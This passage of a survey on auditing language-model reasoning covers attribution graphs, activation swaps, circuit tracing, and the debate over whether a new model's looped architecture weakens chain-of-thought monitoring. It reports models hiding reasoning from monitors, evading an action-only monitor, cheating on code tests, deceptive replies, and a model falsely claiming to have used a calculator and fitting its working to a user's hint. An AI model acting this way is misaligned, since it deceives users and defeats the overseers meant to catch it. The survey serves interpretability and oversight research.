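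Because the lines in between stay fixed, these arrows represent direct effects. A missing arrow is therefore closer to showing conditional independence than it would be in a graph of total effects, though this applies only to the wording of this one solution. The method has trouble with redundancy because if two lines both contain the 32, deleting either one has little effect, and a sum of separate weights has no term for the combined effect of deleting both.

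Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems. They deleted up to 20% of the available units, starting with those each method ranked as most influential, and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 3–19% higher than the better version of a masking method from *Thought Anchors*. Doubling the number of deletions improved AttriCoT's score by less than 1%. The test suits AttriCoT because both work by deleting text.

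Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the intermediate text back to the question. (The term "attribution graph" also refers to graphs of a network's internal features, which are different.) They define the nodes as tokens, but use sentences in their experiments to save computation. An existing method scores the influence of each earlier sentence on each later one. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the arrows into each generated sentence add up to 1. With these weights in a matrix A, the total influence along all paths is

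A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the last line of the pizza solution takes 0.1 of its influence directly from the words about large pizzas, 0.1 from the words about small ones, and 0.4 from each of the two earlier lines. The first line depends only on the large pizzas, while the second takes 0.8 from the small pizzas and 0.2 from the first line. The large pizzas then have a total influence of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.58 on the last line, and the small ones have 0.42. Counting only direct influence would give 0.1 for each.

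Walker and Ewetz tested this on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. The score was the fraction of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair share of the influence. Adding up the paths raised the smallest model's score from 0.24 to 0.42 with a method that blanks out sentences. The best average for any model and method was 0.64, so even those graphs misjudged more than a third of the relevant sentences. The rescaling also hides information. A line the model would have written anyway still has arrows adding up to 1, and a sentence that made a later line less likely gets no arrow to it. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction and do not claim that it shows the network's internal computation.

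Project Ariadne treats the question, the reasoning steps and the answer as nodes in a graph. Khanzadeh had an agent based on GPT-4o answer questions, then reversed the logic of its first step and had it rewrite the rest. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated how similar the new answer was to the old one. Khanzadeh counted a violation if the answers were nearly the same despite the reversed step. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge questions, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that the answers do not depend on much of the written reasoning.

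The paper also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in a later step, so that conclusion does not follow. If the model writes "22", then "wait, that should be 32", and ends at 48, the answer may well depend on the written correction. Comparing only the answers does not distinguish this case from a model that ignores its own reasoning. The sample behind the three percentages is also unclear. The paper describes 500 questions in its set-up but 30 audited chains in its discussion, and the percentages could not all come from 30 chains.

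### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

An edit to the text can change the answer because the model responds to the inconsistency the edit introduces, even if the answer didn't depend on the edited step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to avoid this by leaving the text unchanged and altering the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each token.

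The researchers gave small Qwen3 models a list of invented facts and asked questions that required the models to chain together two to six of them, stating each intermediate result. For each step, they also ran the model with one fact altered to change that step's result, and saved the activations at the word stating the result. They then swapped the saved activations into the original run at the matching word. They had arranged the facts so that, if the model relied on that step, its final answer would change to a particular word they had worked out in advance.

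In the 4-billion-parameter model, 76.9% of 851 swaps at the eighth layer produced the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% of swaps at random places. Editing the written word produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its stated steps, most of all on the easiest questions, where the gap was 20 points.

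Imperfect swaps may explain at least part of the gap. To check the method, the researchers also swapped the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write everything after it. They treat this as the upper limit of what a swap can achieve, and it worked only 83% of the time. The network's lower layers still carry the original word after a swap, so some swaps probably failed even though the model was using the step. The true rate could therefore be anywhere between the two figures.

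The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, relied on its steps much less as questions got longer. Its rate fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step questions, while the larger model's rate stayed at 75–79%. Text edits gave figures 9 to 19 percentage points higher for the small model, which would have hidden some of this weakness. Both rates include only runs that gave a correct answer in the right format, and only 120 of the small model's 250 runs did.

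### Importance judged from the text

An auditor without access to the model may have to guess which steps matter by reading them. Du and colleagues had language models do this, with poor results. The best untrained judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

They also trained models on the measured advantages. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55–60% of the steps that these models flagged most confidently (the top 0.5%) changed the outcome. In solutions with a correct answer, only 8–16% did, although about 72% was possible given the noise. The decisive step may be easier to find in wrong solutions partly because it is often the line that states the final answer. So a reader has a fair chance of finding where a solution went wrong, but little chance of finding the step that made a correct solution work.

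Other comparisons also found language models worse than other methods at identifying which steps matter. In the search for small sufficient sets, letting Gemini 2.5 Pro choose and rank the steps left larger sets than deleting steps in random order, for all five models and both sets of problems. Gemini sorted steps into removable and important ones with at most 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Small classifiers using the reasoning model's activations at each step reached at least 80%. In the tests of AttriCoT on GSM8K, measured rankings scored 1.4 to 2.3 times as high as the best rankings by a language model.

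Measured importance is also easy to misread, because a model that is likely to succeed from the first step may still need to write out its reasoning. In Du and colleagues' data, 61% of a small model's solutions were likely to succeed from the first step when its long reasoning mode was on, up from 24% when it was off. They conclude that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But every rollout behind that figure includes a chain of thought, so a high chance of success at the start shows only that the model will probably find some route to the answer when it writes out its reasoning.

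### Text the model would never have written

The main objection to deleting or masking text is that it puts the model in a situation it would never meet in normal use. If a solution jumps from the question to "32 + 16 = 48" without the two multiplications, a change in the model's behaviour might be a reaction to the strange text rather than to the loss of those steps. The earlier blackmail experiments show that this can matter, since sentences the model could have written itself had larger effects than inserted ones.

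| Test | What the network processes | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption (Lanham and colleagues) | A chain with a planted mistake | A language model writes the mistakes, at least 80% of them plausible |
| Search for small sufficient sets | A chain with most steps missing | Rejects text that the model finds too improbable |
| AttriCoT | The original text with a unit missing | Deletes only one unit at a time, or two in a larger version |
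| Summed influence (Walker and Ewetz) | Text with sentences blanked out | One version fills the gaps with another model's predictions |
| Project Ariadne | A chain whose first step is reversed | The model can respond to the change in its own words |
| Activation swaps | Unchanged text with activations from a related run | Control swaps at random places and from unrelated questions |
| Advantage (Du and colleagues) | Unchanged text | None needed |

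The search for small sets uses perplexity as a safeguard. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. A shortened chain scores 1 if its perplexity is no higher than the original chain's, and 0 if it is as high as when the correct answer directly follows the question. The search accepts only chains that score at least 0.8. This rules out the worst cases, but perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so it can still hide one abrupt jump.

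Walker and Ewetz's results suggest that unnatural text had only a small effect on the padded arithmetic problems. Replacing sentences with predicted text instead of blanking them out improved their graphs' scores by one to four points. But the problems were simple, and the replacement text came from a different model, so the tested model might not have written it.

Resampling avoids the objection, but it assigns an advantage of zero to any step that the model always writes, whether or not the model uses it. An auditor can find out whether the model uses such a step only by artificially changing the text or the activations. The steps that a model always writes are often the plain, correct ones that an auditor would most expect the answer to depend on.

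## Reasoning that is never written down

Apart from the activation swaps, the tests described so far delete, replace or resample text, so they can only examine steps that the model wrote. Suppose someone asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo, and a model replies "krone". Answering takes two steps, from Oslo to Norway and from Norway to the krone, but the reply doesn't mention Norway. A graph of the written steps has two nodes, the question and the answer, with one arrow between them.

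If the model had replied "euro", an auditor couldn't tell from this graph whether it had placed Oslo in Finland, which uses the euro, or had identified the right country but chosen the wrong currency. A correct reply is also ambiguous, because the model may have first identified the country as Norway, or it may only have learned in training that "Oslo" and "krone" often appear together. If the model had written "Oslo is the capital of Norway", the auditor could replace Norway with Finland and see whether the answer changed, but here there is no written step to replace or resample.

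### How computation stays out of the text

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer works on vectors (lists of numbers) from the layer below, both for the current token and, through attention, for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward along the text, but it can return from a higher layer to a lower one only through a written token, which enters the network at the bottom. If a network with 100 layers answers immediately, its longest series of calculations that each depend on the one before is about 100 layers long. Writing 1,000 tokens first extends that to about 100,000.

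Some newer designs lengthen the reasoning that is never written down. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A Chinese explainer, 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), cites a 2025 Google paper in which k layers run L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks.

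In continuous thought, the program feeds the vector at the top of the stack back in as the next input instead of drawing a token, so the model can take many steps without writing anything. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry up to 65,536 bits of information, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares small models that reason in text, in vectors or not at all. In one of its problems, John writes 20 pages a day and wants to write three books of 400 pages. The model that reasons in text writes 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60 before giving its answer. The other two write only "The answer is 60", so a reader can't tell them apart.

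Continuous thought also removes the randomness from the intermediate steps. The vectors are a fixed function of the text before them, so rollouts can't branch until the model writes its next token. An auditor could still change a vector, but would first have to find out what it represents. A probe might detect the 1,200 in John's problem, but the auditor would then have to show that the model used it. A claim about what a vector represents should be easier to defend if training tied the vectors to known steps. The comparison includes two vector-based systems: SIM-CoT, which has strong supervision of this kind, and CODI, which has weak supervision.

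### Why hard tasks were supposed to need text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about safety on the limited depth of transformers. It discusses monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. A model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit much of the model's reasoning and still reveal a plan.

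Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning. Long planning takes more dependent steps than the network has layers, so the model has to write down some of its reasoning, using its chain of thought as working memory. People can usually read that chain because models learn to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks hard enough to require written reasoning from tasks where the model tends to think out loud but could manage without it, since that habit may disappear.

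They acknowledged that the premise has limits, since the part of the reasoning that is written down may look harmless and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They also warned that models built to reason in vectors might not need to write down any of their thoughts, and that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more of it internally.

### Capability without a chain of thought

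Researchers can measure how hard a task has to be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. They make the model answer without written working and compare its success with the time people take on the same tasks. The result is a time horizon, the typical human time for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* proposes this horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it in its chain of thought. Across the 14 models tested, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, the horizon doubled about once a year. On that trend, the horizon was a little under two minutes when Korbak and colleagues published their paper.

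| Model | Tasks | Time horizon without written working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge and other areas | About 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 benchmarks of a similar range | 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15–40 minutes |
| Best model before Astra in the UK institute's tests | Mathematics | About 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics | About 40 minutes |

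OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the broader estimate of its horizon, 15–40 minutes. The paper's researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the horizon had kept doubling once a year from GPT-5.5's three minutes, reaching 15–40 minutes would have taken two to four years. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need one step after another, such as following a chain of look-ups like the Oslo question but with more links, so the gain is less likely to be just better recall of facts.

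The estimate is rough because the tests have become too easy. The same researchers report that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 on four. The model's 50% point is hard to locate because it now fails so few tasks.

The mathematics figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. Its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), the human times are those of strong students in mathematics competitions. AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September, was 30 minutes, but AISI warned that contamination might have inflated it, since the model could have seen some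 of the problems in training.

AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. In its own tests of this ability, which researchers call controllability, OpenAI found a steep rise. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These tests don't measure how often models leave things out unprompted.

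When a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor can still check its actions. In AISI's least protected simulated test environment, however, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts broke the restrictions without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and excluded the runs in which it refused. The monitor caught almost every attempt that needed the most complex actions.

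### What remains of the premise

Networks have limited depth, so the premise of the 2025 paper still holds for sufficiently hard tasks. A full day's work is about 12 times as long as the mathematics problems that Astra can solve without writing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked on extra mathematics problems alongside its main task, and a monitor looking for such work found it in every case.

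The premise now covers far fewer tasks, though, and it never guaranteed that the text would contain what an auditor needs. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, compares the chain to the notebook of someone plotting a revolution, who may need to write down train times but can do so without mentioning the plot. Harder tasks don't reliably make chains more revealing, either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which studies models trained on automatically checked answers, found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks.

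A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can also leave more out between the steps of a long solution, even one that requires 200 written steps. In a graph of Astra's written mathematics, a single arrow could represent work that would take a good student half an hour. The arrow might correctly show that the later step depends on the earlier one, but an auditor would have to redo the missing work to check whether the later step follows.

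### The dispute over Astra

Two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Its source said the technique would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking, though this was not necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He thought the amount of recurrence in Astra was probably limited, and was more worried that developers would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had recently helped investigate a hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. His colleague Buck Shlegeris feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively and make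 the models' reasoning impossible to monitor.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation in Astra and the company's other leading models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He warned that confused reporting could set off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also helped write the 2025 paper. Tomek Korbak, that paper's first author, who was working at OpenAI at the time, attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruled out the architecture and direct training pressure on the chains as causes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he saw a serious risk that developers would keep adding loops.

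No one in this dispute denies that monitorability has declined, but they disagree about how much of the decline comes from looping. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka also sees no evidence that looping is to blame. He argues that stronger models write shorter chains because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less (his article is available in Chinese as 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*). For example, GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable for it. This is a reasonable explanation of shorter chains, but it doesn't explain Astra's results on tests that allow no chain.

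*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability can't be the whole explanation, because the decline is larger than the earlier trend would predict and was concentrated in tests where the model's reasoning could count against the model. The commentary adds that if OpenAI is right that capability is the cause, that would be worse, since a company can undo a change of architecture more easily than it can stop making models more capable.

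On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which studied how each stage of a model's development affects its controllability and its capability without a chain. Capability without a chain improved as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning that the model predicted ordinary text better before any further training. Some architecture changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains as they grow more intelligent.

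The link with perplexity makes sense, because ordinary text is full of conclusions stated without the reasoning behind them. A model that predicts "krone" after a sentence about Oslo has to infer the currency within one pass through its layers. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation, and adds that looping can further increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The correlation supports OpenAI's account, and so does the time horizon, which had been doubling for years before anyone reported looping in a leading model. But architecture can also contribute, according to both analyses, and OpenAI had not published the details of Astra's design when the dispute broke out, so outsiders could not calculate how much of the jump came from the loops.

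### Rewarding chains that reveal the output

If training can make chains less informative, it may also be able to make them more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a chain for carrying information about the output that follows. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains and outputs. The program then calculates how probable each output o would have been after its own chain z and after each of the others:

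reward = (1 / length of o) × [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

The second term is an average over sampled chains, so it estimates the probability of the output given the prompt alone. Suppose that three of four chains for the pizza problem lead to 48 and one leads to 38, and that after each chain the model gives that chain's result with probability 0.98 and the other result with probability 0.02. If we count each answer as one token, the chains that lead to 48 each score log(0.98 / 0.74), or 0.28, and the chain that leads to 38 scores log(0.98 / 0.26), or 1.33. Four empty chains that all give 48 the same probability would each score 0.

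The wrong solution earns the highest reward because its output is the hardest to predict without it. The reward depends on how much a chain helps a reader predict the output, and a chain with bad arithmetic can still do that. The researchers cap the reward to concentrate training on the least informative chains. They also penalise changes in how the model responds to a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could earn rewards by inventing a private code in which, say, "let me think" meant 48.

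Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose chains had become less informative in different ways.

| What had degraded the chains | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for brevity (GPT-OSS-120B) | Judged monitorability on science questions, out of 4 | 3.48, down from 3.79 | 56% of the loss recovered |
| Training against a monitor (Qwen2.5-7B) | Share of cheating programs that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
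| Training documents that described a monitor (GPT-OSS-120B) | Share of deceptive replies that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The scores in the first row combine two qualities from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025): whether a chain contains all the reasoning the output needs, and whether a person can follow it. Their gain is modest in absolute terms, about 0.18 points on the four-point scale. In the programming test, simply rewarding longer chains raised the share of cheating the monitor caught to only 3.9%, so extra length explains little of that improvement.

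Training also changed what the models did. In the programming test, the share of cheating programs fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of correct ones rose from 11% to 49%. To find out why, the researchers had one version of the model write programs from the other version's chains. The gain came mainly from the new chains, which the original model could also turn into correct code. This is good evidence that the programs depended on the written reasoning.

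The evidence is weaker for models whose chains had not been degraded. Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method to measure the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. That share rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5% on science questions and from 15% to 18% on ethical judgements. The error ranges overlap so much that chance could explain both increases.

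*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that a monitor needs the chain of thought to carry some information about the model's output. More of this information doesn't guarantee a useful chain, because the monitor may fail to extract it or may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anwar and colleagues have not established whether their gains in monitorability last through further training, particularly as models become better at reasoning without text.

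The reward also has little effect where unwritten reasoning is most reliable. If a model answers "krone" with near certainty after any chain, the two terms in the formula are almost equal, so every chain gets a reward close to zero, whether or not it mentions Norway. An auditor who wants to know if the model used Norway as an intermediate step has to look for it in the network's activations.

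## Tracing the computation inside the network

If a model uses Norway to get from Oslo to the krone, something in its activations should represent Norway, though probably not a single neuron. Most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, perhaps because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers need nodes with clearer meanings before they can draw a useful graph of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, for getting such nodes and connecting them.

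### Replacing neurons with features

Besides attention, a transformer uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token separately. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to produce close to the same output from the same input. It has far more units, called features, than the MLP, but a penalty during training keeps almost all of them at zero on any one token. With so few active at once, each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a mention of Texas.

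Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder, for the small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is about 22%.

When a transcoder replaces all the MLPs at once, its errors build up from layer to layer. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

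### Building a graph for one prompt

The substitute agrees with the model half the time, which is too unreliable for an audit, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's at every token and layer, and add this difference back in as an error node. Error nodes have arrows to later nodes but none coming in, and nobody can tell what they represent.

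The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These patterns set how much each token draws on each earlier one. They fix the scaling factors that keep the network's vectors at a steady size in the same way. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

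Fixing the attention patterns makes influence easy to divide up. Attention between two tokens depends on products of numbers from both, and there is no single correct way to share out a product between its factors. With the patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active the source is and wₛₜ is the combined strength of all the direct routes between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Norway" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say krone" feature, and a "currency" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4. If an error node contributes −0.1, the total is 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.2. The "say krone" feature becomes active if this is above its threshold.

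Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It scores each node by its total influence on the output along all paths, using the same kind of matrix sum that Walker and Ewetz apply to sentences. The standard settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows. Pruning left 55 nodes for one prompt about an acronym.

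People then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered, so the researchers merged them into one node. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried worked for every case.

The labels are a weak point even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because the texts that activated it usually continued with a 5, but it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They caught mistakes like this by plotting each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no complete list of cases to check for a feature labelled "harmful request".

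### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a question much like the one about Oslo. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

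The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that prepare the model to name a capital. Together, the two groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin". Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", as expected from a memorised link.

A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

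They also replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features that represented California. In the original Dallas sentence, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap, a form of interchange intervention, is good evidence that the model looks up the capital of whichever state its activations represent, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento.

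The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the path through Texas and how much on the shortcut. The researchers had to push some features well outside their normal range, and harder for some replacements that weren't US states. An effect under these conditions shows that a connection exists, but it may have less influence in an ordinary run.

The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's computation.

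### Arithmetic on the page and in the network

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1. Every step is valid, so checking the explanation would not reveal that the model had used a different method. The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have influenced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

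Interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had kept the 90 and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model output 91.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning written before the answer. In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its text suggested. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

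In a third example, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to match. In the square root example, the model kept its own answer whatever the user suggested.

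Checking only the multiplication would turn up no error, since 0.8 × 5 is 4, but the graph shows that the number came from the user. However, the researchers already suspected what they would find when they chose this example, and an auditor with an unfamiliar chain could not choose that way. They warn that their method would quite likely miss important computation in a safety audit.

### What the graph leaves out

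A graph built with fixed attention patterns doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt".

The problem is more serious with multiple-choice questions, which many tests of faithfulness use. When the model was asked what year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it chose B because a feature that marks the correct option was active there. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the cosine example, the graph also does not show why the model used the user's hint.

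Error nodes can also hide the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, with the spelling scrambled, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

The standard graph includes only active features, so it omits causes that consist of a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. If a name is familiar but the model has learned little about the person, it may invent an answer because these features are off. Researchers have to suspect such a cause before they can look for it.

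As in the sentence graphs built by resampling, a missing arrow doesn't establish conditional independence. The program may have pruned the arrow, or the influence may run through attention.

Tracing influence through attention is possible in principle. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each token, so researchers can score each pair. But with 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every attention head, one of the units that operate in parallel within an attention layer. Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention layers, but many papers still treat attention patterns as fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, describes tracing the causes of attention as a separate, harder problem.

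### A substitute with different workings

A transcoder learns to reproduce each MLP's outputs, but it could compute them differently from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change to the corrected substitute and to the original model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. After more layers, the effects differed much more, especially in size.

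The graphs are still informative about the original model. When the researchers switched off one feature in that model and measured the change in another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They held the attention patterns fixed in these experiments, so the correlation provides little evidence about influence that runs through attention.

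Some of the differences come from choices that make the graph easier to read. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. It also removed a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other over several layers, so the simpler graph is inaccurate if the original model has that loop.

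### One graph for each token

An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt. The last line of the pizza solution alone has several tokens, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, graphing every token in a 1,000-token chain would take about two weeks on one GPU. Someone would then have to read the graphs, and even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes.

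Training the transcoder takes additional computing time, but it only has to be done once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the graphs. The software works only on models whose weights are public, so an outside auditor of a closed model would need the developer's cooperation.

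Tracing only the tokens that state a result would take less work, but the model may have made its decision elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers activated features for a different word there, the model ended its line with the new word in 70% of 25 poems. The graph for "rabbit" includes the features at the line break, so it shows the plan, but someone who traced only a few other words might not find it.

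Other researchers reduce the work by combining nodes or leaving them out. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a chain of thought and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) merge all the features at each token into one node and find that the shape of the graph differs between right and wrong answers. The merged graph is smaller, but it no longer shows which concept was active at a token.

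*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* introduces FlashTrace, which analyses a whole span of text at once and is over 130 times faster than earlier methods. It traces influence back through the written reasoning to the original input. It would therefore help an auditor find which sentence of a long document an answer depended on, but its output doesn't include intermediate steps that the model leaves unwritten, such as Norway when it links Oslo to the krone.

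### Training networks to have smaller circuits

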